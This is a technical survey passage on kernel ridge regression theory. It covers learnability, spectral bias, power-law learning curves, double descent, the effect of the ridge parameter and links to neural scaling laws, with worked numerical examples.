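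| Sollich (2001) | σ² | (σ² + error in the matched case)/n | No |
| Bordelon and colleagues | λ | (λ + t)/p | Labels have no noise |
| Canatar and colleagues | λ | κ/P | No |
| Jacot and colleagues | Nλ | ϑ | Yes |
| Simon and colleagues | δ | κ | Yes |

Here p, P and N all stand for the number of training examples, and t solves an equation equivalent to the one for κ.

Statisticians meanwhile used random matrix theory to derive equivalent equations for linear ridge regression. The problem is nearly the same, since kernel ridge regression is linear ridge regression on the kernel's features, but Simon and colleagues remark that the two groups worked largely unaware of each other. The statisticians assumed Gaussian-like features, so their theorems were rigorous from the start. For kernels, Misiakiewicz and Saeed proved in 2024 that the test error concentrates around the predicted value under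 a set of abstract conditions, which *Learning between the peaks* (2026) restates and applies. Researchers now use the formula as a tool, and it is the central piece of existing theory in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026).

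## Which functions are learned first and how error falls with more data

Solving the test-error formula at each sample size gives a learning curve, the graph of test error against the number of training examples, n. For a fixed kernel, target and noise level, only κ and the quantities that depend on it change along the curve. As n grows, κ falls, and a mode's learnability passes one half when κ drops below the mode's eigenvalue. Regression therefore learns the modes with the largest eigenvalues first, which theorists call spectral bias.

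The table is for the 1,600-mode kernel from the previous section, without a ridge. Each cell in the last two columns gives values for three modes, with eigenvalues 0.9, 0.1 and 1/90, in that order. Each error is for a noiseless target that consists only of the corresponding mode.

| Training examples | κ | Learnabilities | Test errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 0.9 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.01 | 0.35, 1.13, 1.36 |
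| 400 | 0.1 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.019, 0.48, 1.56 |
| 1,009 | 0.011 | 0.99, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.0005, 0.032, 0.81 |

Without a ridge, each new example adds one unit of learnability. Simon and colleagues showed that each mode's share of this unit is proportional to Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ), which is largest for half-learned modes. At 400 examples, a mode in the middle group gains almost three times as much from the next example as a mode in either of the other groups.

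Learnability plotted against the logarithm of the eigenvalue follows the same S-shaped curve for every kernel and dataset, and more data only shifts this curve towards smaller eigenvalues. Simon and colleagues found that the learnabilities of trained finite networks also fall on this curve, with as few as 8 training examples.

### Task-model alignment

Learning some modes first helps only if the target lies mostly in those modes. To measure this, Canatar and colleagues define C(k) as the fraction of the target's total squared weight that lies in the k modes with the largest eigenvalues. They call the match between the target and the kernel "task-model alignment". If one target has a higher C(k) than another at every k, its test error, divided by its total squared weight, is lower at every sample size.

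Without noise, this relative error is E₀ times an average of (1 − Lᵢ)², in which each mode counts in proportion to its share of the target's weight. E₀ is the same for both targets, and (1 − Lᵢ)² is smaller for modes with larger eigenvalues, so moving weight towards those modes can only lower the average.

Canatar and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits with the NTK of a two-layer network. One task was to tell 0s from 1s, and the other was to tell 8s from 9s. The error fell much faster for 0s and 1s. The faster rise of C(k) for that task could explain this, but the eigenvalues could not, since they were very similar in both tasks. The researchers also compared MNIST with CIFAR-10 using a Gaussian kernel, and again the eigenvalues were similar but the values of C(k) were very different. In both experiments the measured learning curves closely followed the formula. C(k) is only a rough guide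 here, because the theorem compares two targets on the same inputs, whereas these tasks use different images.

### Evenly spread inputs give steps

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and rotations leave the kernel unchanged. The roughly dᵐ/m! modes of degree m then share one eigenvalue. Since K(x, x) is finite, the eigenvalues of degree m add up to a constant cₘ that does not grow with d, so each is about m!cₘ/dᵐ. Going up one degree therefore lowers the eigenvalue by a factor of order d.

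Now let n lie well above dᵐ and well below dᵐ⁺¹. In the equation for κ, the modes up to degree m contribute at most 1 each, and there are far fewer than n of them. Modes of higher degree have eigenvalues far below κ, so each contributes about λᵢ/κ. If c is the sum of all their eigenvalues, the equation becomes n ≈ (c + δ)/κ, or

κ ≈ (c + δ)/n.

The modes that are too weak to learn act like an additional ridge of size c. When n is much larger than dᵐ, the eigenvalue m!cₘ/dᵐ is much larger than κ, so regression needs around dᵐ examples to learn the degree-m part of the target.

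In 1,000 dimensions, for example, there are 1,000 linear modes, about 500,000 quadratic ones and about 167 million cubic ones. With 20,000 examples, regression without a ridge recovers most of the linear part but at most about 4% of any quadratic mode. The test error then stays almost flat until there are hundreds of thousands of examples.

Misiakiewicz and Montanari state as a theorem that when n is between dᵐ and dᵐ⁺¹ and not too close to either, the error against the true target approaches the target's squared weight in degrees above m. This holds for every ridge parameter from zero up to some constant, and no other kernel that depends only on the inner product of the inputs can do better. The kernel must give positive weight to every degree, because regression never learns a degree with zero weight. The theorem also covers the NTKs of fully connected networks of any depth, so depth makes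 little difference for inputs of this kind.

### Power-law eigenvalues give a power of n

The steps come from large groups of equal eigenvalues with wide gaps between them. If the eigenvalues instead fall smoothly as a power of their rank, the error falls smoothly as a power of the number of training examples. Let λᵢ = i⁻ᵇ with b above 1, and let the target have squared coefficients vᵢ² = i^(−1−s), so that their sum beyond the first k modes falls as k⁻ˢ. Assume for now that there is no noise and no ridge.

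The first step is to find κ. The learnability of mode i is 1/(1 + κiᵇ), which stays near 1 until i reaches about κ^(−1/b) and then falls away. The sum of the learnabilities is therefore a constant times κ^(−1/b). Setting it equal to n gives

κ ∝ n⁻ᵇ.

The number of modes with eigenvalues above κ is thus proportional to n, and is about 0.64n for b = 2. By the same calculation, the squared learnabilities sum to (1 − 1/b)n, so E₀ equals b at every large n and does not affect the exponent.

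The second step is the bias. The modes that regression has not learned contribute the weight of the target beyond roughly the first n modes, which is proportional to n⁻ˢ. The learned modes also leave a small error, (κ/λᵢ)²vᵢ² = κ²i^(2b−1−s). If s is below 2b, most of this comes from the modes near the threshold, and the total is again proportional to n⁻ˢ. If s is above 2b, most of it comes from the first few modes, and the total is proportional to κ², or n⁻²ᵇ. Hence

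test error ∝ n^(−min(s, 2b)).

Statisticians express the two assumptions as a capacity condition, on how fast the eigenvalues fall (here b), and a source condition, on how fast the target's coefficients fall compared with the eigenvalues. The usual parameter for the source condition is r = s/(2b), and the target has a finite kernel norm if r is above 1/2. The exponent is then 2b·min(r, 1).

In *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* (2021), Cui, Loureiro and colleagues estimated b and r for several real datasets from the kernel matrix and the labels, without fitting the learning curves. For classifying MNIST digits as even or odd with a degree-five polynomial kernel, they found b = 1.2 and r = 0.15. The predicted exponent is 2 × 1.2 × 0.15 = 0.36, and the slope of the measured curve was close to that. At this rate, halving the error takes about seven times as much data.

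With a Gaussian kernel on the same digits, b was 1.65 and r was 0.097, which gives an exponent of 0.32. The eigenvalues fell much faster, but the error did not. When r is below 1, the exponent equals s, the rate at which the target's remaining weight shrinks from mode to mode. Every r that Cui and colleagues measured was far below 1/2, so if the fitted power laws continue indefinitely, none of these targets has a finite kernel norm.

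Without a ridge, label noise adds (b − 1)ε² to the error against the true target, and this amount does not shrink with more data. With the best ridge parameter for each n, the error keeps falling, but for r below 1 the exponent drops from s to s/(1 + s). In the MNIST example, the exponent drops from 0.36 to 0.26, so halving the error takes about 14 times as much data instead of seven.

Statisticians had proved the slower rate years before physicists reported the faster one. Cui and colleagues showed that the rates differ because of noise, and not, as had been suggested, because the older results describe the worst case and the newer ones the average case. Both kinds of analysis give the same exponents under the same conditions. With little noise, the error falls at the fast rate first and switches to the slow rate at a sample size proportional to ε^(−1/(br)) when br is at most 1/2. For the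 MNIST exponents, reducing the standard deviation of the noise tenfold makes that sample size about 360,000 times larger, so an experiment with slightly noisy labels may never reach the slow rate.

These derivations assume Gaussian features. Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024) bounded the error without that assumption in *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression*. They obtained the same rates when the ridge parameter is at least comparable to n times the nth eigenvalue. With a weaker ridge, the noise term can behave differently. In their ridgeless experiments, it stayed level for the Laplacian kernel but grew with n for the NTK of a network with one hidden layer. The noiseless rate still holds with a weak ridge if the target has a finite kernel norm. For rougher targets, such as those in the image tasks, the bound they proved falls more slowly with n, so the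 support for the faster rate is mainly experimental.

### Inputs that vary more in some directions than in others

*Learning between the peaks* derives the kernel's eigenvalues from the distribution of the inputs, rather than assuming a power law for them as above. Its kernel is a polynomial in the inner product of two inputs. The inputs are Gaussian in d dimensions, with variance proportional to j⁻ᵃ along the jth direction and a total variance of 1. When a = 0, the variance is the same in every direction, and the learning curve has the steps described above.

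A mode of degree m is built from products of m input coordinates, and its eigenvalue is proportional to the product of their variances. *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (Wortsman and Loureiro, 2025) had already described how the decay of the input variances carries over to the kernel's eigenvalues. *Learning between the peaks* makes the result exact in the limit of large d for a up to 1.

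When a is below 1, the largest variance is about (1 − a)/d^(1−a). With d = 1,000 and a = 0.5, the main direction has 1/62 of the total variance, compared with 1/1,000 for evenly spread inputs. A degree-m mode built from the main directions therefore has an eigenvalue of order d^(−m(1−a)) instead of d⁻ᵐ. Since κ is still of order 1/n, regression learns this mode with about

d^(m(1−a))

examples. For a quadratic component (m = 2) with the same d and a, that is of order 1,000 instead of 1,000,000.

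The lower threshold applies only if the target lies mostly along the main directions. In the paper's model, the coefficient of a mode built from directions j₁, …, jₘ is proportional to (j₁ × … × jₘ)^(−ω). If ω is above 1/2, the first few directions hold most of the target's weight, so the lower threshold applies. If ω is below 1/2, the weight is spread over a large share of the d directions, and regression still needs about dᵐ examples, although it learns somewhat more of the degree-m part with that many.

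A target that depends on a single random direction has ω = a/2 on average, which is below 1/2 whenever a is below 1. Uneven inputs therefore do not lower the threshold for such a target. This result relies on a conjecture that Hermite polynomials, a standard family for Gaussian inputs, can replace the kernel's true eigenmodes. Numerical tests support the conjecture.

When a exceeds 1, the sum of j⁻ᵃ converges, so a few directions hold most of the variance however large d is, and the inputs are effectively low-dimensional. The kernel's eigenvalues then fall as i⁻ᵃ, apart from logarithmic factors, which is the power-law case with b = a. For targets with ω above 1/2, the steps disappear and the ridgeless bias falls as n^(−(2ω−1)), with the decay exponent capped at 2a. This agrees with the exponent derived above, with s = 2ω − 1.

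Without a ridge, noise adds an amount proportional to (a − 1)ε² to the error, whatever the sample size. With a fixed positive ridge, this contribution falls to zero as n^(−1+1/a). For targets with ω below 1/2, the error still falls in steps. Ridgeless regression learns the degree-m part of these targets only once n exceeds dᵐ, and a fixed ridge delays this until n reaches about dᵐᵃ.

### When more data make the error worse

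In the table at the start of this section, the error for a target in the weakest modes rises from 1.36 to 1.56 between 103 and 400 examples. The error with no data is 1, so training on the first few hundred examples makes predictions of this target worse.

The effect is already present with a single training example. Take inputs on a sphere, a kernel that rotations leave unchanged, and a target that consists of mode i. Without a ridge, the fitted function is K(x, x₁), scaled to pass through the one label. On average its mean square is Σⱼ λⱼ²/(Σⱼ λⱼ)², which adds to the error. Its average overlap with the target is λᵢ/Σⱼ λⱼ, which lowers the error by twice that amount. The error therefore rises if

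λᵢ < Σⱼ λⱼ²/(2 Σⱼ λⱼ).

Simon and colleagues derived this condition from the test-error formula for any kernel. A ridge adds δ to the sum of the eigenvalues in the denominator. In the 1,600-mode example, the right-hand side is 0.30, so the error initially falls only for targets in the strongest group. It initially rises for targets in the two weaker groups, because regression fits their labels mostly with stronger modes.

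Error can also peak later in the learning curve, for a different reason. When the eigenvalues drop sharply near the nth one, regression almost fully learns roughly n modes and learns almost nothing of the rest. The sum of the squared learnabilities is then close to n, which makes E₀ very large.

The extreme case is a kernel with N equal eigenvalues and no others. Suppose the target has mean square 1, the noise has variance ε² and there is no ridge. For n below N, every learnability is n/N, and the error against the true target is

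1 − n/N + ε² n/(N − n).

With N = 1,000 and ε² = 0.2, this gives an error of 0.7 at 500 examples and 1.9 at 900, and the error diverges at 1,000. Once there are more examples than modes, the noise begins to average out, and the error falls to 0.2 at 2,000 examples. Canatar and colleagues found that the bias falls steadily throughout, so the variance alone causes the peak. The same was true of the milder peaks they measured on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after adding label noise with variance 0.5. A related peak, known as double descent, can occur when the amount of data stays fixed and the network's width grows.

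Evenly spread inputs can produce one such peak per step, near n = dᵐ/m!. Within the mth step, the problem behaves like the one with N equal eigenvalues, with an effective ridge and an effective noise level. The effective ridge is the sum of δ and all higher-degree eigenvalues, divided by the sum of the degree-m eigenvalues. The effective noise is the sum of ε² and the target's weight in higher degrees, divided by its weight in degree m, so a peak can appear even without label noise. When the effective ridge is above 1, the error rises at some point only if the effective noise exceeds 1 plus twice the effective ridge. In deeper networks with activation max(z, 0), the eigenvalues fall more slowly with degree, which makes the effective ridge larger in the early steps and the peaks smaller.

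With the uneven inputs of *Learning between the peaks*, drops in error and peaks in variance can occur at different sample sizes. For a target along the main directions, the bias drops at about d^(m(1−a)) examples. But most of the degree-m modes lie in other directions, and regression begins to fit them only at around dᵐ examples. The variance still peaks there, without a matching drop in bias. The peaks shrink as a approaches 1 because the eigenvalues within each degree spread out and no longer drop sharply at any point.

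### What this implies for neural scaling laws

The loss of large neural networks falls approximately as a power of the amount of data, the number of parameters and the amount of computation. These relationships are called neural scaling laws, and kernel regression with power-law eigenvalues is one of the few models in which theorists can calculate the exponent of such a law. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) points to power-law spectra in natural images, the internal representations of language models and the intermediate features of other networks, so it is reasonable to assume power-law eigenvalues.

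In the kernel model, the error is proportional to κ^(2r) when r is below 1, and a shortage of any resource keeps κ from falling. With n examples, κ cannot fall below κ₀, which is proportional to n⁻ᵇ. Training time also limits κ. Stopping gradient descent on the mean loss at time t has nearly the same effect as setting the ridge parameter δ to n/t. By the equation for κ, κ is at least δ/n, so it stays above 1/t. For the MNIST exponents above, error falls as n^(−0.36) if data are the limit and as t^(−0.3) if time is.

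Simon and colleagues used these two limits to explain the deep bootstrap, Nakkiran and colleagues' observation that networks trained on small and large datasets have nearly the same test error early in training. In the kernel model, this is because 1/t is still far above κ₀, so more data would not help and the training and test errors are almost equal. Once 1/t falls below κ₀, more data would help, but longer training would not. Simon and colleagues reproduced the effect with a residual network on CIFAR-10 and with kernel ridge regression on MNIST, and the curves for different dataset sizes separated in the same way.

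Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, calculated the whole course of training for power-law eigenvalues, including training with random noise in the weight updates. They found that more data speeds up the learning of every mode. But the weights fluctuate more around their average as training continues, so the test error can reach a minimum and then rise.

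Width is the third limit. A model with N random features can represent at most N independent functions, so beyond some point adding data no longer lowers its error. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a model of this kind, introduced by Maloney and colleagues in 2022. The model's loss falls as a power of N, and the exponent depends on how fast the input variances and the target's coefficients decay.

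Canatar and colleagues saw the effect of finite width in a two-layer network with 50,000 hidden neurons and 25-dimensional inputs. The network's test error matched the kernel prediction only up to a certain sample size, while the error of regression with the infinite-width kernel continued to match it beyond that point. They attribute the difference to the network's random initial weights, whose effect on the error no longer averages out when the number of examples is large compared with the width.

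*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) models a network that receives examples of a regression problem in its input and must solve the problem without changing its weights, so this is not a plain kernel model. The network's loss is approximately a sum of four power laws, one each in training time, width, depth and the number of examples in the input. The exponents for width and for the number of examples both equal the rate at which the target's weight beyond the first k modes falls with k. If only the width or only the depth grows, the loss levels off at a value set by the other. For a fixed amount of computation, the best depth is proportional to N^b, where N is the width and b is again the exponent of the eigenvalues.

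These models assume power laws in the data and the target to derive a power law in the error, so they do not explain why natural data have power-law spectra. Most also keep the features fixed, which determines the exponents before training starts, whereas a network that learns features may improve faster with more data or training.

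## What the ridge parameter does

The ridge parameter δ enters the test-error formula only through the equation for κ. For a given kernel and sample size, δ determines κ, which in turn determines every learnability, the overfitting coefficient E₀ and the error. A larger δ raises κ, which increases the bias by lowering every learnability. It also lowers E₀, the factor that multiplies the bias. Whether a ridge helps depends on which effect is larger.

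Setting δ to zero does not usually set κ to zero. The value of κ at δ = 0, written κ₀, is positive if the kernel has more modes than there are training examples, because at κ = 0 all the learnabilities would be 1 and would add up to more than n. If the kernel has no more modes than examples, κ falls to zero along with δ, and regression becomes ordinary least squares. *Double Descent in Quantum Kernel Ridge Regression* (2026) derives both cases.

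The modes that regression fails to learn keep κ₀ above zero. In the 1,600-mode example with 400 training examples, κ₀ is 0.1, and the 1,100 weakest modes account for 110 of the 400 units of learnability. Deleting these modes and setting δ = 11 leaves κ at 0.1, because δ/κ is then also 110. The error for a noiseless target in one of the strongest modes falls only from 0.019 to 0.018. Ridgeless regression with the full kernel is therefore already regularised about as strongly as regression without the weakest modes and with a ridge of 11.

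Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, recall an older argument for the same effect. A little independent noise in every feature of every input is nearly equivalent to adding δ to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, because the noise increases each diagonal entry by nearly the same amount and barely changes the other entries.

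### Three readings of δ

The first reading is the one in the definition: δ is the price of complexity, charged per unit of squared kernel norm. For a network in the lazy regime, it is a penalty on the squared distance of the weights from their starting values. (Outside that regime, weight decay also affects which features the network learns.)

In the second reading, δ is the variance of the label noise that Gaussian process regression assumes. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) adds to the kernel a second one that equals δ when two inputs coincide and zero otherwise. It shows that the smallest-norm function that passes through all the labels under the combined kernel is the sum of the ridge solution and a noise function, which equals the ridge solution's residual at each training point. In the two-point example with δ = 0.5, the noise function is 0.375 at one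 training point and −0.125 at the other. It is zero at any new input, so it doesn't affect predictions there.

In the third reading, δ is the inverse of training time. Suppose gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors starts from an output of zero and runs for time t. It leaves a fraction e^(−kt) of the training error along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix with eigenvalue k. Ridge regression leaves a fraction δ/(k + δ), which is 1/(1 + kt) if δ = 1/t. Both fractions are close to 1 when kt is small and close to 0 when it is large. If the loss uses the mean instead of the sum, training is n times slower, so time t corresponds to δ = n/t.

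Early stopping matches ridge regularisation only approximately. In the two-point example, stopping at t = 2 gives a prediction of 0.66 at the test point, while the corresponding ridge of 0.5 gives 0.525. Simon and colleagues rely on a proof by Ali and colleagues that the two methods still generalise very similarly.

### The deep bootstrap

With the third reading, one can calculate when the deep bootstrap ends, that is, when models trained on datasets of different sizes stop having nearly the same test error. If training time t is fixed, δ = n/t grows with n, and the equation for κ implies

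1/t ≤ κ ≤ 1/t + (Σᵢ λᵢ)/n.

Once n is well above t times the sum of the eigenvalues, κ is close to 1/t, and further examples cannot lower it. For power-law eigenvalues λᵢ = i⁻ᵇ, Simon and colleagues also found how κ moves between its two limits when n is large:

(κ₀/κ)^(1/b) + 1/(tκ) = 1.

The value of κ changes from about 1/t to about κ₀ at around t = 1/κ₀, which is later for larger datasets. The training error is 1/(tκ)² times the test error, so it starts to fall well below the test error at about the same time.

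For a noiseless target in one of the strongest modes of the 1,600-mode example, increasing the training set from 400 to 4,000 examples lowers the test error from 0.36 to 0.29 at t = 1. At t = 100, the same increase lowers it from 0.023 to 0.0002.

Simon and colleagues used the NTK of a fully connected network with four hidden layers to distinguish MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9, varying δ instead of training time. The formula closely matched the measured error curves, and 1/κ₀ marked the time at which the curve for each sample size separated from the common curve. They had no such prediction for the residual network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy loss, momentum, data augmentation and a falling learning rate, whose kernel could change during training. Its curves have the right shape, but this is weaker evidence than a match with predicted values.

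### Papers that write nδ

Many papers, including that of Hastie and colleagues, follow a common convention in statistics and minimise the mean squared error plus λ‖f‖², where λ is the penalty's coefficient and not an eigenvalue. Their λ corresponds to δ = nλ. At any one sample size this is only a change of units, but if λ stays constant as n grows, δ increases in proportion to n. Holding training time fixed while adding data has the same effect.

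With constant δ, κ falls to zero as n grows, so regression eventually learns every mode that has a positive eigenvalue. With constant λ, κ never falls below λ, so each mode stays shrunk, E₀ tends to 1, and the error levels off. In the 1,600-mode example, δ = 40 and λ = 0.1 are the same ridge at 400 training examples. At 40,000 training examples, the error for a noiseless target in a strong mode is about 0.000001 with δ = 40 and 0.01 with λ = 0.1. Two papers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the error vanishes under a constant ridge, and both can be correct, because they hold different parameters constant. The results below use δ unless stated otherwise.

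### When the best ridge is positive, zero or negative

The table uses the 1,600-mode case with 400 training examples and a target in one of the strongest modes. Errors in the last column include the noise in the test labels.

| δ | κ | Learnability of the target | E₀ | Test error, no noise | Test error, noise variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 4.16 | 0.012 | 1.05 |
| −3.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 2.27 | 0.015 | 0.58 |
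| 0 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.92 | 0.019 | 0.50 |
| 25.4 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 1.40 | 0.046 | 0.40 |
| 40.2 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.062 | 0.39 |
| 122.6 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 1.15 | 0.15 | 0.44 |

With noisy labels, the best ridge is about 40. The model loses some of the signal at that value, but it fits much less of the noise. Without noise, any positive ridge increases the error, and the best value is about −8.

The closed-form solution still makes sense when the ridge δ is negative. The weak modes already act as a ridge, and for this target they shrink the signal more than is useful. A negative δ cancels part of that shrinkage, and the learnabilities then add up to more than n. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) gives the lower limit on δ, at which the squared learnabilities add up to n and E₀ becomes infinite. In the example, this limit is about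 δ = −9.1.

When δ is negative and modes outnumber examples, the solution also stops being the minimum of the penalised error. No minimum exists, because the part of the weight vector that the data do not constrain can grow without limit. *A Ridge Too Far* (Kim and Oh, 2025) shows that a minimum exists for negative ridges only if the data constrain every feature direction.

Differentiating the test-error formula gives a simple rule for the sign. At δ = 0, a small positive ridge lowers the error if

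Σᵢ Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² / [Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + ε²] < Σᵢ Lᵢ²(1 − Lᵢ) / Σᵢ Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ).

Both sides are weighted averages of learnability. On the left, each mode is weighted by its contribution to the bias, and noise counts as a mode with learnability zero. On the right, the weights depend only on the kernel and the sample size, and are largest for half-learned modes. If the left side is larger, a small negative ridge lowers the error instead.

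In the example, the right side is 0.33. Without noise, the left side is the learnability of the target's mode. A negative ridge therefore helps with targets in the strong modes (0.9) or the middle ones (0.5), and a positive ridge helps with targets in the weak modes (0.1), even though every label is correct. For the strong target, noise of variance 0.25 reduces the left side to 0.03. The two sides are equal at a noise variance of about 0.0175, where the best ridge is exactly zero.

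The conditions that statisticians have proved are special cases of this comparison. If all the eigenvalues are equal, all the learnabilities are equal too. The two sides are then equal without noise, and any noise makes the best ridge positive. Hastie and colleagues proved that the best ridge in this case is the sum of the eigenvalues times the ratio of the noise variance to the target's mean square. The same value is best for unequal eigenvalues if the target's squared coefficients are on average proportional to the eigenvalues, as a Gaussian-process model assumes.

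In *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition*, Richards, Mourtada and Rosasco (2021) studied a kernel with strong and weak modes, as many of each as there are training examples. They proved that zero ridge beats a small positive one if enough of the target lies in the strong modes and the label noise is low enough. For example, if the strong eigenvalue is nine times the weak one and the whole target lies in the strong modes, this holds for noise variance up to 1/32 of the target's variance.

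Richards and colleagues also point out that an estimator that knew how the target was distributed over the modes would not fit noisy labels exactly. Zero ridge is best here only among ridge estimators, because the kernel norm penalises strong modes too heavily for such a target. This fits the second reading of δ. If the Gaussian-process model is right, the best δ is the noise variance, so a best δ of zero despite noise is a sign that the model is wrong about the target.

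Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, split the error into a part from label noise and a part from the signal. A larger ridge always reduces the noise part, but a negative ridge minimises the signal part when the signal is concentrated in directions with high variance. Patil and colleagues removed most of the assumptions about the data. They proved that the best ridge is never negative when examples outnumber features, and that when features outnumber examples, it is negative if the left side of the comparison above exceeds the right at every κ > κ₀.

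The last two results require training and test data from the same distribution. Patil and colleagues removed digits from the MNIST test set but not the training set. The best ridge parameter fell from 1.03 in their units to 0 when they removed the 3s and 4s, and to −0.48 when they also removed the 2s.

In other models too, δ only makes up the difference between the regularisation a problem needs and what it already has. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) adds pure-noise features to a linear regression. The best ridge is then the usual positive value minus the shrinkage caused by the extra features, so it can be negative. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026), some training labels follow a rule and the rest are random facts to memorise, and only some kernels need a positive ridge.

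In practice neither the target nor the noise is known, so one has to choose δ from the training data.

### Double descent in width

So far the kernel has been that of an infinitely wide network. A random-features model, in which only the last layer trains, has a kernel with at most as many modes as it has features. Let N be the number of features. Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More Is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, derived its test error for any N, n and δ. Without a ridge, the result agrees with an earlier one by Bach. For N above n, it is

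E₀[Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + ε²] + n/(N − n) × [Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)vᵢ² + ε²],

where the learnabilities and E₀ are those of the infinite-width kernel. The first term is the infinite-width error and the second is the cost of finite width. For N below n, the error is

n/(n − N) × [Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)vᵢ² + ε²],

with the learnabilities that the infinite-width kernel would have with only N examples. Both expressions diverge at N = n.

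The next table lists the errors calculated from these results for random features drawn from the 1,600-mode kernel, with 400 examples and a target in one of the strongest modes. The errors include the noise variance of 0.25.

| Number of features | Test error, no ridge | Test error, best positive ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.04 | 0.72 |
| 400 | Infinite | 0.56 |
| 800 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.39 |

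Without a ridge, the error falls from 1.25 with no features to 0.99 with about 150, as in the textbook trade-off between bias and variance. It then rises to infinity at 400 features and falls again to well below its earlier minimum, a pattern called double descent. A model chosen at the first minimum, as is usually advised, would have twice the error of a very wide one.

The error peaks where the model loses its built-in regularisation. Without a ridge, the effective regularisation of the random-features kernel is κ₀(1 − n/N) when N is above n, and zero otherwise. In the example it is 0.1 at infinite width, 0.05 with 800 features and 0.009 with 440, where the error is 4.0. Near N = n, the model has barely enough features to fit the labels, so it needs very large coefficients, which magnify noise. Hastie and colleagues explain the second descent similarly. With more features, the smallest-norm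 solution can spread the fit across them and needs smaller coefficients.

A positive ridge keeps the effective regularisation above zero at every width, which removes the infinite peak in the error. A small ridge can still leave a finite peak, but with the best ridge at each width, the error falls steadily as width increases, as in the last column of the table.

Choosing the best ridge also removes the peak in error as the sample size grows. For the kernel with 1,000 equal eigenvalues, and with a noise variance of 0.2, it lowers the error against the true target from 0.7 to 0.62 at 500 examples, from 1.9 to 0.40 at 900, and from infinity to 0.36 at 1,000.

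### More features and more data

Simon, Karkada and colleagues proved that this holds in general. According to their formula, adding either examples or random features never increases the test error of a random-features model if δ takes its best non-negative value each time, so an infinitely wide model performs best. Each addition strictly lowers the error if the kernel can learn any part of the target.

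The proof that more data lowers the error at the best ridge is easiest to see at infinite width. If we start with the best ridge at n examples and add more examples, we can raise δ until κ returns to its old value. The learnabilities and the bias are then unchanged, but E₀ = n/(n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²) is smaller because n has grown, so the error is lower. The best ridge for the larger dataset can only lower it further. For more features, we again raise δ until the learnabilities return to their old values, and check that the rest of the formula decreases.

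A test of the formula on CIFAR-10 used 256 training images and between 10 and 10,000 random features. The task was to separate images of things people ride, such as ships and horses, from images of things they don't, such as frogs. The measured errors closely matched the predictions. With the best ridge, the errors fell steadily as the number of features grew.

The theorem depends on the Gaussian-features assumption. It also requires all the features to be independent draws from one distribution, so that adding features brings the model closer to the same infinite-width kernel. If later features are less informative than earlier ones, adding them can increase the error. Hastie and colleagues analysed a linear model in which each new feature has the same variance as the earlier ones but explains less of the target. Even with the best ridge parameter, the error was lowest when the number of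 features was close to the number of examples.

### When the training error should be close to zero

The theorem does not give the size of the best ridge. *More Is Better* measures it by the ratio of training error to test error, which equals (δ/(nκ))². The ratio is 0 without a ridge and approaches 1 as the ridge grows.

For power laws, the sign rule gives the answer in a few lines. Take eigenvalues λᵢ = i⁻ᵇ and squared coefficients vᵢ² = i^(−1−s), with s below 2b. At large n and without noise, the left side of the comparison is s/(2b) and the right side is (b − 1)/(2b). The best non-negative ridge is therefore zero if

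s ≥ b − 1.

At equality, the target's squared coefficients fall as fast as the eigenvalues. The condition therefore requires the target to be at least as concentrated in the strong modes as it would be under a Gaussian-process model with this kernel. When the inequality is strict, a negative ridge would do even better.

If s is below b − 1, the best ratio of training to test error is

[(b − 1 − s) / ((b − 1)(1 + s))]²,

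which is always below 1 and stays close to zero when the condition only just fails. Label noise is tolerable up to a point. The best ratio still tends to zero if the noise variance, divided by the test error that the same model would have without noise or ridge, is at most (s + 1 − b)/(b(b − 1)).

Simon, Karkada and colleagues call this obligatory overfitting, because a ridge large enough to make the training error a sizeable fraction of the test error raises the test error by a constant factor, however large n is. The exponents that Cui and colleagues measured for MNIST with a polynomial kernel, b = 1.2 and s = 0.36, satisfy the condition. With these values, a ridge that holds the training error at a quarter of the test error makes the test error 17% higher than with no ridge. The condition still holds with noise up to two-thirds of the noiseless test error. It fails on the same digits with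 the Gaussian kernel (b = 1.65, s = 0.32), where the optimal ridge leaves the training error at about 15% of the test error even if every label is correct.

These exponents are estimated directly from the kernel matrix and the labels, which *More Is Better* shows to be unreliable. On synthetic data with b = 1.1 and s = 0.3, fitting straight lines to the eigenvalues and coefficients on logarithmic axes gave b = 0.90 and s = 0.37. *More Is Better* instead estimates b from how fast κ₀ falls with n, using one over the trace of the inverse kernel matrix as a proxy for κ₀, and s from how fast the ridgeless test error falls. This gave b = 1.13 and s = 0.30.

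They then applied this second method to MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), using the NTK of a ten-layer convolutional network. On all four datasets, test error was lowest when training error was close to zero. When they added label noise, the best ridge became positive. The two exponents also predicted how test error changed with the ridge, both with and without added noise. They fitted the height of each curve to the data and estimated s from ridgeless test errors, so only the shape of the curves was a prediction.

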